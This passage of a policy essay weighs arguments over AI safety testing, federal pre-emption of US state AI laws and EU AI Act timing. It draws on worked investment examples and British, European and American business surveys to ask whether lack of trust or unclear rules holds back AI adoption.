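American opponents of state AI laws also worry about differing rules. They want federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, and its allies asked Congress for temporary pre-emption to provide a "single, predictable standard" while Congress worked on a lasting one (*Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). President Trump's executive order called for one minimally burdensome standard, "not 50 discordant State ones" (quoted in Grant, *Trump's 90-day Countdown on Federal vs. State AI Regulations*).

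The burden of 50 sets of rules depends on how they differ. If each state requires different facts about the summariser, its developer can write one long document that satisfies them all. This takes more legal work, but the product stays the same. If one state makes hospitals keep every draft summary for inspection and another makes them delete drafts at once, the developer has to build two versions or leave one of the states. Deployers have the same problem, since a hospital chain operating in ten states has to follow ten sets of rules. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Executive Order Carries Benefits for Providers, Users* (2026) argues that a national standard would help both users and providers of AI.

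The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, warned in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that inconsistent or heavy state rules could slow AI adoption. It estimated that pre-emption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption. S&P Global (2025) reports that CCIA also expects the government to pay less for what it buys.

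But Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Because the estimate assumes that state laws slow adoption, it cannot show that they do. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about 12%. Even the number enacted is a poor measure of the burden on any one company. For example, a law about faked election videos would cost the summariser's developer nothing.

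Pre-emption can mean replacing many rules with one, or banning state rules and putting nothing in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that supported pre-emption, complained in *After Reconciliation* that businesses would now face inconsistent and rapidly changing state rules. Trump's order then told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws. The law firm Fenwick, in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, told clients that their compliance burden might fall if the order succeeded, but that they should prepare for legal uncertainty while states resisted. Trying to make the rules uniform can therefore make them less predictable for a while.

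People who oppose having 50 different sets of state rules can still support compulsory testing, and in 2026 some legislators began to combine pre-emption of state laws with stricter safety rules. A House draft in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft in September would have overridden state laws, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

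The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have since moved away from full uniformity. The original bill would have stopped states from adding requirements on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under changes Representative Lori Trahan described in November, state laws more protective than the bill would remain in force. Developers would have a national minimum but still have to check for stricter state rules.

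### Waiting for the rules

The best-known European complaint is about rules that companies could not yet interpret. In July 2025, the 44 chief executives whom Fuelle and Lang cited wrote to the European Commission, which proposes and helps enforce EU law, to ask for a two-year delay. The EU AI Champions Initiative, the business coalition behind the letter, now lists 58 signatories. They include the AI developer Mistral, but also Lufthansa, the supermarket chain Carrefour and the sugar producer Südzucker, which are mainly interested in using AI. The signatories blamed "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" for endangering "the ability of all industries to deploy AI".

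Much of the complaint was about timing. Duties for general-purpose models were due to start the next month, but the EU had not published the code of practice that would help companies meet them. Duties for high-risk uses were due a year later, and the guidelines and standards were still unfinished. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* notes that the executives did not dispute the law's principles. They also asked for simpler rules, so greater clarity alone would not have satisfied them. Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* cites Eurostat figures showing that about 8% of larger EU companies also named unclear legal consequences as a barrier to using AI.

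Uncertainty about future rules can delay an investment even before any rule applies. Suppose a firm is considering a project that costs 100, such as rebuilding its customer service around AI. It can start now or wait a year, by which time the government will have settled the rules. The project will be worth 150 under light rules or 60 under strict ones, and the firm thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

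| | Gain under light rules | Gain under strict rules | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 50 | −40 | 5 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 50 | 0 | 25 (about 23 today) |

If the firm starts now, it gains 5 on average. If it waits a year, it can go ahead under light rules and drop the project under strict ones. Waiting gains it 25 on average, which is worth 25 / 1.1 ≈ 23 today at a discount rate of 10%. The firm therefore waits, although starting now is profitable on average. It would start now only if it were at least about 90% sure of light rules.

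Now suppose the government announces a rule today that makes the project worth 115. This is much worse for the firm than light rules, but the firm starts at once because it can gain 15 by starting now and only about 14 by waiting.

The firm might still prefer the uncertainty, because waiting was worth about 23 to it and the known rule is worth only 15. So a company can sincerely complain about unclear rules and still lobby against the clear rule that would get its project started soonest. A government that wants adoption should not assume that companies will ask for the policy that makes them invest earliest.

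The example also assumes that the firm cannot get its 100 back. A hospital that rents a summariser by the month can cancel if strict rules arrive, so it risks little by starting now. The example further assumes that the firm loses fairly little by waiting. If starting now brought in an extra 20 in the first year, starting now would be worth 25 on average, and the firm would go ahead. Uncertainty about rules is therefore more likely to hold back large, slow projects than subscriptions to existing products.

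By the same reasoning, the two-year pause would have helped only if the EU had used it to make the rules clearer or cheaper to meet. If the firm in the example had to wait two years instead of one to learn the rules, waiting would still be worth about 21, so it would delay for two years. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), from civil society groups, opposed any delay and said there was no "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary or would work. The Commission also refused to delay, and its spokesperson said "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. But the EU later postponed the high-risk duties, which gave companies a reason to doubt the next deadline.

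### Clear rules can still be costly

Part of the case against safety requirements is therefore an objection to unclear or changing requirements, which clear ones could resolve. Removing rules does not always make the law clearer. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reports that in 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed law intended mainly to clarify who is liable for damage involving AI. Without clear liability rules, a hospital may not know whether it or the developer would have to pay if a missed allergy harmed a patient.

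Opponents reply that a clear rule can reduce adoption more than an unclear one, because a company can understand a rule perfectly and still be unable to afford it. A flat fee of 15,000 drives out the developer with 500 customers even if the government announces it years ahead, and a six-month test takes six months however clearly the law describes it. A foreign developer may leave Britain precisely because it knows what the law requires. In the investment example, a known rule that made the project worth 95 would stop it for good, whereas under the uncertain rules the project would have had an even chance of going ahead a year late.

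Legislators sometimes have to choose between a rule that is clear and one that is easy to meet. Omaar objected to European contract terms that require the data behind an AI system to be complete and free of errors, because this is often "not feasible, practical, or necessary". The AI Act requires this only "to the best extent possible", which is easier to meet but leaves developers to guess how many errors a regulator will accept.

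## Two dissenting views of trust, safety and adoption

People who think testing speeds AI adoption and those who think it slows adoption both assume that safety policy strongly affects how much AI a country uses. Many of them also judge safety policy by that effect. Some researchers reject the assumption because they think firms and public bodies change slowly whatever the rules are. Others, including some with a background in national security, object to judging safety policy by its effect on adoption, because they think a government should protect the public from serious harm even if fewer people use AI as a result.

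### Organisations change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think how fast it transforms society depends more on how fast people and organisations change. In their view, many AI chief executives wrongly expect superintelligence to overcome the human and organisational obstacles. Some of the industry's harshest critics share that expectation, so they focus on slowing model improvement. Other people recognise the obstacles but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want more research by people who take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously.

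Narayanan and Kapoor had given the historical reasoning in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to technologies such as electricity, which took decades to make factories more productive. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory around electric power, with new layouts, new ways of organising work and different training.

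A hospital has similar work to do before a note summariser saves any time. It has to train staff, decide who checks each summary, and connect the product to its records, which may sit in several old systems. Suppose this takes 18 months. A three-month safety test delays nothing if it runs while the hospital does this work, but it adds three months if the hospital has to wait for the product's release before starting. A minister might gain more time by helping hospitals with their records than by cutting the test.

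Trust could still matter in such a market. Suppose that out of 100 hospitals, 30 have the staff to install the summariser and 60 trust it, and a hospital needs both to adopt it. If trust is equally common in hospitals with and without the staff, 18 hospitals adopt it (60% of 30). A convincing test that raised the number that trust it to 90 would raise adoption to 27. But the hospitals with skilled staff may already trust the summariser, because their staff can check it themselves. In that case all 30 adopt it without a test, and a test would not increase adoption because the hospitals it reassures have nobody to install the summariser.

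European figures give some support to the idea that organisations determine how fast AI is adopted. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* reports that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, ranging from 42% in Denmark to about 5% in Romania. The AI Act applies in both countries, so it cannot easily explain the gap between them, although it could be slowing adoption in both. Large firms were also more likely to use AI than small ones, at about 55% compared with 17%. In an OECD survey, half of small firms named a lack of skills as their main obstacle.

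The Next Web also blames a lack of capital, but its evidence for this is weaker. AI companies in the United States raised about $194 billion in venture capital in 2025, while those in the EU raised $15.8 billion. Venture capital mostly goes to companies that make AI, so these figures are weak evidence of whether a Romanian manufacturer can afford to use it.

Many firms that use AI have changed little. The Next Web cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 88% of organisations regularly used AI for at least one function, but only 6% credited it with at least 5% of their operating profit. A government that only counted users would regard nearly all these firms as successes. The survey's sample probably leans towards large companies.

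### Safety as one of the obstacles

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason AI spreads slowly in high-stakes uses. One of their examples is a tool made by the hospital software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did very well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what they already knew.

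This was a large evaluation gap, and hospitals have good reason to adopt tools slowly when such gaps are possible. An independent test on ordinary wards could have led them to reject this tool and perhaps choose a better one. So even if organisations usually determine how fast AI is adopted, testing might increase adoption in medicine. But hospitals were already using the tool when its faults emerged, so concern about safety does not always slow adoption soon enough.

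Kapoor and colleagues also accept that some safety rules delay AI's benefits. AI may find promising drugs faster, but each drug still needs clinical trials, which take years because of regulations and the risks to patients. They ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations. They also criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Opponents of safety requirements would agree with much of this, but Kapoor and colleagues see existing institutions as a source of stability and want to reform them. They also want to make society more resilient, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do.

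The best reply to them is that AI may soon do some of the work that organisations now lack the skills to do. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent might connect a summariser to a hospital's old records and train the staff to use it. The shortage of skills would then ease as models improved, and any remaining distrust or costly regulation would matter more. Some complaints about skills may also be complaints about trust. A hospital that says it lacks skilled staff may mean that nobody there can tell whether the summariser works, which a credible test would partly solve.

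It would count against the view that organisations determine how fast AI is adopted if firms with similar staff, budgets and data adopted it at very different rates depending on whether they could see independent test results. So would a lasting rise in use after one country relaxed a safety rule, with no such rise in similar countries. If small firms without specialists caught up with large ones as models improved, slow organisational change would look like a temporary obstacle.

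If organisations do set the pace of adoption, a minister can require tests without reducing adoption much. But the minister also can't promise that the tests will increase it, so the main reason for requiring them has to be safety.

### Safety for its own sake

Metreweli, the head of MI6, argued for testing AI because it could be dangerous. Metreweli (2026), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, told the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, that increasingly autonomous tools could bring "unprecedented danger" at a time of international tension. She feared that AI might speed up access to chemical and biological weapons and help people attack critical infrastructure, according to Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*.

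She asked developers to have independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, to give defenders priority when a model has serious offensive capabilities, and to keep a human at the decision point as systems become more autonomous (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). Giving defenders priority could deliberately slow adoption. For example, a hospital's security team might get a model early to find and repair weaknesses while ordinary customers waited.

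"Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said. This is literally true of open-weight models. A developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who downloaded the old one can keep using it. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, said in August 2026 that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. A developer can still switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but doing so cannot undo an attack. In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to disable access to two such models (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*).

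Business Quarter reports that Metreweli wanted testing before release to become an established requirement for AI, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Passengers probably fly more because they trust the inspections. But a regulator that finds a dangerous fault in an aircraft will ground it even if airlines have to cancel thousands of flights, and nobody asks the regulator to show that this will increase air travel. The case for checking AI beforehand is stronger in one respect, since a released model may be harder to withdraw than a faulty aircraft. However, aviation and medicines regulators have decades of experience in deciding what to measure, and a general-purpose model has far more uses than a medicine.

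Medicines regulators also approve drugs with serious side effects if the benefits are large enough. A government can therefore protect safety for its own sake and still count what patients lose when a useful product arrives late. It can consider a test worthwhile even if the test doesn't attract extra users.

Metreweli also compared worldwide spending on AI, which she put at more than £2 trillion a year, with the AI Security Institute's funding, which she put at £80 million, or 0.004% of that. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets global spending against the budget of one country's institute. Much of the £2 trillion presumably pays for chips and buildings, whose cost has little to do with the cost of a good test. It would be more useful to know how many of the most capable models the institute can test properly before release.

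### Tests that depend on growth

A minister who introduces tests because they increase the use of AI has no reason to keep them when they reduce it. In the worked example of a market for AI products, barring products that failed the test kept most unreliable ones out of use, but it also reduced total use. A minister with only an adoption target would leave the failed products on sale. Such a minister would probably also prefer a test that reassures buyers to a test for rare but terrible misuse, which would mostly harm people other than the buyers.

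Recent decisions give mixed evidence on whether governments and companies behave this way. Reynolds put access to models ahead of a legal duty to test, the kind of trade that people who put safety first worry about, though he gave safety reasons too. But OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had failed its internal safety tests, and confirmed this the day before its annual developer conference, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Cancels Release of Newest Model Due to Safety Concerns* (2026). The cancellation was presumably expensive, but it came soon after the summer's break-ins, when another failure would have been especially damaging. OpenAI might decide differently once public attention has moved on.

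Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, does not want safety to depend on companies' goodwill. The Council on Foreign Relations published Nguyen's article, *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, in September 2026, two days after the leaders of four American AI companies agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees and the freedom to publish their findings with limited redactions. Lin reports that in October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can still make METR withhold some information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture.

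Nguyen welcomed the promises but pointed out that AI companies often pay the same evaluators for testing and hire away their staff with better pay. The article proposes that companies disclose how they fund outside reviewers and give money to an independent nonprofit, which would fund the evaluators. Company experts who work temporarily for an evaluator would follow clear rules on conflicts of interest.

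Nguyen also wants Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry polices its own members with legal backing. It would fund and certify evaluators, set rules, respond to incidents and enforce standards. Companies could no longer abandon a test just because it had become expensive, but Congress could still weaken the body later.

Nguyen also makes the growth argument. At the Council's events, leaders from government, finance and technology said they wanted assurance that AI was reliable and controllable, and thought this would help remove barriers to deployment. They also named affordability as a key condition. People who attend a think tank's events on AI are not a random sample. Still, it is consistent to think that assurance is good for business and that the law should require it even when it isn't.

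### What safety-first policies can cost

Supporters of the growth argument can reply that making it helps to secure funding for testing. In October 2026 the British government promised an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory. It said Britain would gain AI's economic benefits only if its services and businesses could withstand the threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced protection from threats together with help for British AI firms. Ministers might have provided less money if safety had been the only reason, but this is uncertain, because the break-ins had just given them a strong reason to spend on safety.

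A more serious objection is that slower adoption can itself cause deaths, so even a minister who ignored growth could have a reason to skip a test. Suppose a three-month test delays a medical product that would save four lives a month, so 12 people die because of the delay. If the test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, it saves 10 lives on average, and a minister who counted only lives would skip it. If the chance is 1 in 500, the test saves 20 lives on average, and the minister would require it. Nobody knows such chances to within a factor of two, and many people would give extra weight to an irreversible disaster.

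A required test may also push users towards models that nobody has tested. Nguyen notes that companies and institutions are exploring open-weight models, mostly from China, for high-stakes decisions. If testing delays an American model or makes it expensive, a hospital may download one of these instead. Metreweli proposes seeking agreement with China on testing and evaluation.

Evidence could weaken the case for particular tests, though adoption figures cannot show that preventing serious harm is unimportant. Pre-release testing would be harder to defend if it rarely found dangers that developers then fixed, or if it led many users to switch to untested models. The prediction that governments will drop tests that slow growth would look wrong if governments that had introduced tests to promote growth kept them through years of visible lost sales. Britain and the United States kept their testers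 when they turned towards growth in 2025, but most of that testing was voluntary and probably reduced sales little.

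## Is lack of trust what holds adoption back?

Testing can raise adoption only if some people who would benefit from AI avoid it because they do not trust it. Statisticians in Europe, Britain and the United States have asked businesses why they do not use AI. European firms rarely say AI is useless and often complain about unclear law, while most British and American firms with no plans to use AI say it has no use in their business. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the statisticians asked different groups of firms.

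### What European firms said

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys businesses with at least ten workers. The share using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, according to the EU's official data portal, data.europa.eu. Eurostat asked firms why they were not using AI only if they had considered it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at BCCI, the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, reports their answers and, unlike most accounts of the results, the size of the group, which was 11.1% of all firms in the survey's scope. The remaining 69% of firms had neither used AI nor considered it, so the survey did not ask for their reasons.

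The share of all firms that cited unclear legal consequences is therefore

0.111 × 0.536 ≈ 0.06, or about 6%.

| Reason for not using AI | Share of firms that had considered AI and did not use it | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.3% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 6.0% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 52.7% | 5.9% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 17.8% | 2.0% |

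These figures also limit how much clearer law alone could raise adoption. Firms could give several reasons, and only about 30% of the group did not mention expertise, so at most 3.3% of all firms cited legal doubt without also citing a lack of expertise. If firms without expertise would not adopt AI even if the law were clear, removing every legal doubt would raise adoption from 20% to about 23% at best. That gain would be worthwhile, but much smaller than a minister would expect on reading that "54% cite legal uncertainty".

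The limit applies only to firms that had considered AI. Some of the 69% may never have considered it because they had heard the rules were difficult, and some firms that already use AI may use it less than they would under clearer rules.

The low figure for "not useful" is also easy to misread, because Eurostat asked for reasons only from firms that had considered AI, and a firm with no use for it probably never did. So the figure may not be a sign, as Markeviciute took it to be, that most European companies understand that AI could help them.

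### What British and American firms said

*AI Adoption Research*, from the British technology ministry, DSIT, reports a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses with at least five employees, conducted between February and May 2025. Only 16% used AI. Interviewers asked the rest, "Which factors, if any, prevent you from adopting AI in your organisation?", and asked users what had prevented them in the past. Across both groups, 71% cited not having identified a use for AI and 60% cited limited skills or knowledge, while 28% cited unclear or uncertain regulation.

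DSIT then asked firms how significant each of their barriers was, and reported that ethical concerns were the most significant of all. This is true only among the firms that had them. Multiplying the share of firms that named a barrier by the share of those that called it significant gives a rather different order:

| Barrier | Firms that named it | Of those, called it significant | Share of all firms (approximate) |
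|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Unclear or uncertain regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

Regulation still matters to one firm in five by this measure. A higher share of firms planning to use AI, 43%, named it. This is roughly what one would expect if firms start to worry about the rules only after they have found a use for the technology.

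A year later, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found much higher use. In June 2026, 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up from about 12% in September 2023. About 41% said nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. Lack of expertise was among the most common barriers, reported by about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees. Cost affected 7% to 14% of firms, depending on their size. Firms mentioned regulation less often than either.

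These ONS figures exclude firms with fewer than ten employees, some of which DSIT included. They also exclude finance and insurance, where firms are especially likely to take regulation seriously. Of the finance and property firms that told DSIT unclear regulation was a barrier, 81% called it a significant one.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, in the survey period ending 3 May, 19.8% of U.S. businesses had used AI in the two weeks before they responded. The figure was close to 40% in the information sector and about 14% in retail. Earlier figures are much lower, partly because the bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services". Since November 2025 the question has covered any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a business that uses a chatbot only to write letters now counts.

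The bureau added questions about reasons between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those approached (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). North Carolina, where firms use AI about as much as the national average, has published its results. Among firms there with no plans to use AI, 63% said it was not applicable to their business (Smith, *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*). Lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security came next, at 22% each, and only 7% mentioned cost.

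According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 56% of the state's firms had no plans to use AI. So about 12% of all North Carolina firms had no plans and gave worries about privacy or security as a reason. A convincing security test might win over these firms, if they have a use for AI.

A builder who answers "not applicable" may have looked into AI and found no use for it, or may not know what it does. The Australian Government's *AI adoption insights* found that 19% of small and medium-sized firms did not know how to use AI in their business. A mid-sized British retailer told DSIT that it struggled to picture what AI would do in a shop. Several firms like this wanted to see AI succeed in a business of their own size and industry before they considered it. A published trial in a similar business might help them, but an evaluation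 showing that a model is hard to misuse would not.

### Three kinds of certainty

Firms that ask for certainty may want to know that the product works, to know what the law requires, or to have somebody else pay if something goes wrong. Policy documents often treat these as the same concern, although each needs a different remedy.

Suppose the note summariser would save a hospital £200,000 a year in staff time, and one serious error would cost £1.5 million in compensation. The hospital thinks the chance of such an error is equally likely to be 1% or 20% a year. The average loss is 10.5% of £1.5 million, or £157,500 a year, which leaves an average gain of £42,500. A large hospital group might accept this. A small hospital that could not survive a loss of £1.5 million would turn it down.

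With a good test, the hospital could find out which of the two products it was looking at. It would buy the product if the chance of an error was 1%, gaining £185,000 on average, and refuse it if the chance was 20%, keeping its patients safer.

Insurance could increase adoption without making patients safer. An insurer that knew no more than the hospital might charge £175,000 to cover the average loss and its own costs. The hospital would be sure of keeping £25,000, so it could buy the product without finding out whether it was any good. Patients would face the same risk as if the hospital had bought it without insurance. The insurer does have a reason to test the product, because it could then charge much less to insure a good one and avoid insuring a bad one.

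Clear law may provide neither benefit. If a statute clearly makes the hospital liable for every error, the small hospital still will not buy the AI system. A statute that makes the developer liable protects the hospital from the loss, provided the developer can pay.

Most of the official surveys separate these wishes poorly. DSIT's list of barriers had no option for a firm that thought AI too inaccurate, and neither did the eight reasons Markeviciute gives from Eurostat. This probably matters, because firms do report doubts about accuracy when they can. When YouGov asked small British businesses that use software about their main barriers to AI, 65% chose reliability and accuracy, 51% data security and privacy, and 33% regulation and compliance. In the United States, the San Francisco Federal Reserve's *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* analyses owners' open-ended answers to a 2024 survey.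 Some had decided against AI over concerns about accuracy and intellectual property, and others named regulatory limits, cost or lack of time. The Census Bureau comes closest to asking about quality with the answer "technology not mature enough", which 13% of North Carolina firms without plans to use AI chose, according to the NC Department of Commerce.

Doubts about whether AI works could therefore appear as anything from a minor reason for not adopting it to the main one, depending on the answers offered and the firms surveyed. YouGov's respondents already used other software, and such firms are more likely to have a possible use for AI and an opinion about its faults.

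The evidence about legal clarity is better, and it suggests that many firms adopt AI without it. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) is based on interviews with 4,450 businesses, including sole traders, between October 2025 and January 2026. Among those that used AI, 46% did not know of any regulatory guidance on it, and only 19% of those that had heard of some found it clear. So roughly nine in ten businesses using AI were doing so without knowing of any guidance they found clear. Most British businesses are tiny and use AI for undemanding work such as looking things up, so this does not show that a hospital would do the same. Large firms were much more likely to know of the guidance and understand it, perhaps because they have lawyers and more to lose.

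Firms' wish to pass on the loss is the least studied. None of these surveys had a separate question on liability or insurance, though some firms that cited "legal consequences" to Eurostat were presumably worried about compensation. An architecture practice asked DSIT's interviewers who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building's design. Other firms wanted regulation as a safeguard in case something went wrong, which could mean rules to prevent the accident or rules to make someone else pay for it.

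### What stops a trial from spreading

Most of these surveys count a firm as a user if it has one small trial running. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, found that around 70% used AI to some degree in December 2025, but only 7% called their use significant. In Britain, 10% of the AI-using firms in the ONS survey used AI extensively. In the United States, Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI had put it into three or fewer business functions. If governments want growth from AI, the barriers to wider use in firms that already have it may matter more than the barriers to first adoption.

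DSIT asked 700 businesses that used AI what had hindered wider use. Limited skills came first, at 54%, followed by a lack of tools for developing AI models (37%) and no identified use (30%). Unclear regulation and the difficulty of AI projects each hindered 26%, and 24% had ethical concerns. A fifth said they faced no technical barriers. Among large firms, which are probably more likely to try AI on work where mistakes are expensive, the share that named regulation was higher, at 39%. But the gap was even larger for cost, which 43% of large firms named.

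The 100 longer interviews that DSIT commissioned are more revealing about particular decisions. Trust in AI varied, and firms that did not use it were more likely to lack trust, often because they did not understand how it would work for them. Most firms said that their concerns had not prevented or delayed deployment. When concerns had made a difference, the reason was usually a fault or a suspected fault in a product:

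- A transport firm tried cameras that were supposed to detect people and moving objects around its lorries, found them unreliable, and did not install any more.
- Another firm postponed buying a new system because it was not reliable enough to justify the cost.
- One firm was less keen to deploy AI because a client worried about its security.
- Some firms had read reports of hacking or unreliable AI and were put off.

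The lorry cameras are the clearest case of a trial that did not lead to wider use, and the firm lacked certainty that they worked. An independent test might have saved the firm the trial, but it would not have led the firm to buy those cameras. It could have increased adoption only by helping the firm find better ones, if any existed.

A representative of one small business that used AI told DSIT, "You don't know if you're buying something fantastic or not," and blamed a lack of understanding of the new technology. This closely resembles the problem in Akerlof's market for lemons. Some businesses asked for a list of approved AI tools with good reputations. Supporters of testing have buyers like these in mind, but DSIT's interviews did not measure how common they are.

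Technology companies' explanations for slow adoption tend to fit what they sell. *AI initiatives in UK businesses* (Milburn, 2026) describes a survey of 500 British decision-makers for Snowflake, a data software company. The obstacles to wider adoption in that survey were a shortage of skilled staff, poor data quality and data scattered among departments. A lack of skills also ranks first among the barriers in the official surveys, so the vendor may well be right on that point. In The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption*, a director at Nexthink, which sells software for monitoring workplace technology, said that leaders hold back because they cannot see how their staff use AI or whether it is safe. This is plausible, but his only evidence was the ONS adoption figures, which are just as consistent with a lack of skills.

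Purchase records would be more reliable evidence than people's explanations. JPMorganChase tracked payments for more than 500 AI tools by 4.6 million small American firms between 2019 and 2025. It separates firms that have ever paid for AI from those paying in a given period, so its records can identify firms that tried a paid tool and stopped. The bank cannot see why they stopped. It also misses free tools and AI built into other software, and some firms that stopped paying may have switched to those. Nobody seems to have matched such records with information about which buyers had access to test results, a contract that covered their losses or clear legal advice. Until someone does, the claim that a lack of any one kind of certainty stops trials from spreading rests mostly on what managers say.

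### The public uses what it does not trust

Individuals have taken up AI faster than firms have, although many say they do not trust it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent survey on the subject. It was produced by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. Some 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least 20% of respondents, or three in ten regular users, therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. The true share is probably higher, because this minimum assumes that everyone who trusted AI also used it regularly. Some of these users may have been undecided rather than distrustful.

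The survey contains some evidence that trust and use go together. People in emerging economies both trusted AI more and used it more than people in rich countries. But emerging economies differ from rich ones in many other ways, including the age of their populations. Changes over time give less support to the idea that lack of trust holds adoption back. In 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, people had become more worried about AI and less willing to trust it while its use grew.

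Use has continued to grow since then. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide. The ONS found that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education in May and June 2026.

Part of the gap between that 55% and the 35% of British businesses that use AI arises because large firms are more likely to use AI and employ more people. The share of workers whose firm uses AI is therefore higher than the share of firms that use it. In the American data, 18% of firms used AI, but the figure was 32% when Bonney and colleagues weighted each firm by its number of employees. The British figure for workers also includes study, and anything people do without telling their employers. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that employers distrust AI more than their staff do.

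People can have good reasons to use something they don't trust, most obviously when little is at stake. In American firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% used it for writing or editing and 50% for finding information or technical help. A nurse who thinks AI is unreliable can still let it tidy up an email, because the nurse will notice a silly sentence before sending it. The same nurse may refuse to rely on an AI summary of a patient's allergies. A single poll question about whether the nurse trusts AI would not capture both decisions.

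People can also check the output instead of trusting it. Of the AI-using firms that DSIT surveyed, 67% reported significant human input or checking and only 2% reported none. Checking takes time, so a test that made some of it unnecessary would make AI more valuable to people who already use it. Most adoption statistics would miss this benefit because the number of users would stay the same. But some of the reported checking may not happen. DSIT interviewed whoever was responsible for technology at each firm. Gillespie and colleagues asked employees themselves, and about two-thirds of those who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

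Trying AI is also cheap. Of the British firms that used it in early 2025, 27% had spent nothing on it the year before. A bad answer from a free chatbot wastes only a few minutes of the user's time.

Others use AI because they feel they have to. "AI is something you have to use to stay competitive," one small British firm told DSIT, and a large one called it "imperative to survival". A firm under that pressure may adopt a product it has serious doubts about. High adoption therefore doesn't show that the public is content with AI's safety, and ministers can't treat it as proof that no more testing is needed.

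People may trust a company's product but distrust what the company does with their data. In the UK government's data survey, 73% of businesses with digital data said they would be uncomfortable with outsiders training AI models on it, and 41% of the same businesses used AI.

This evidence makes it doubtful that general distrust holds back casual use. We can infer much less from it about uses where mistakes are serious and hard to notice, such as the allergy summary. Buyers would most want an independent test for those uses, which barely affect a count of weekly users.

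### Why stated barriers are weak evidence of causes

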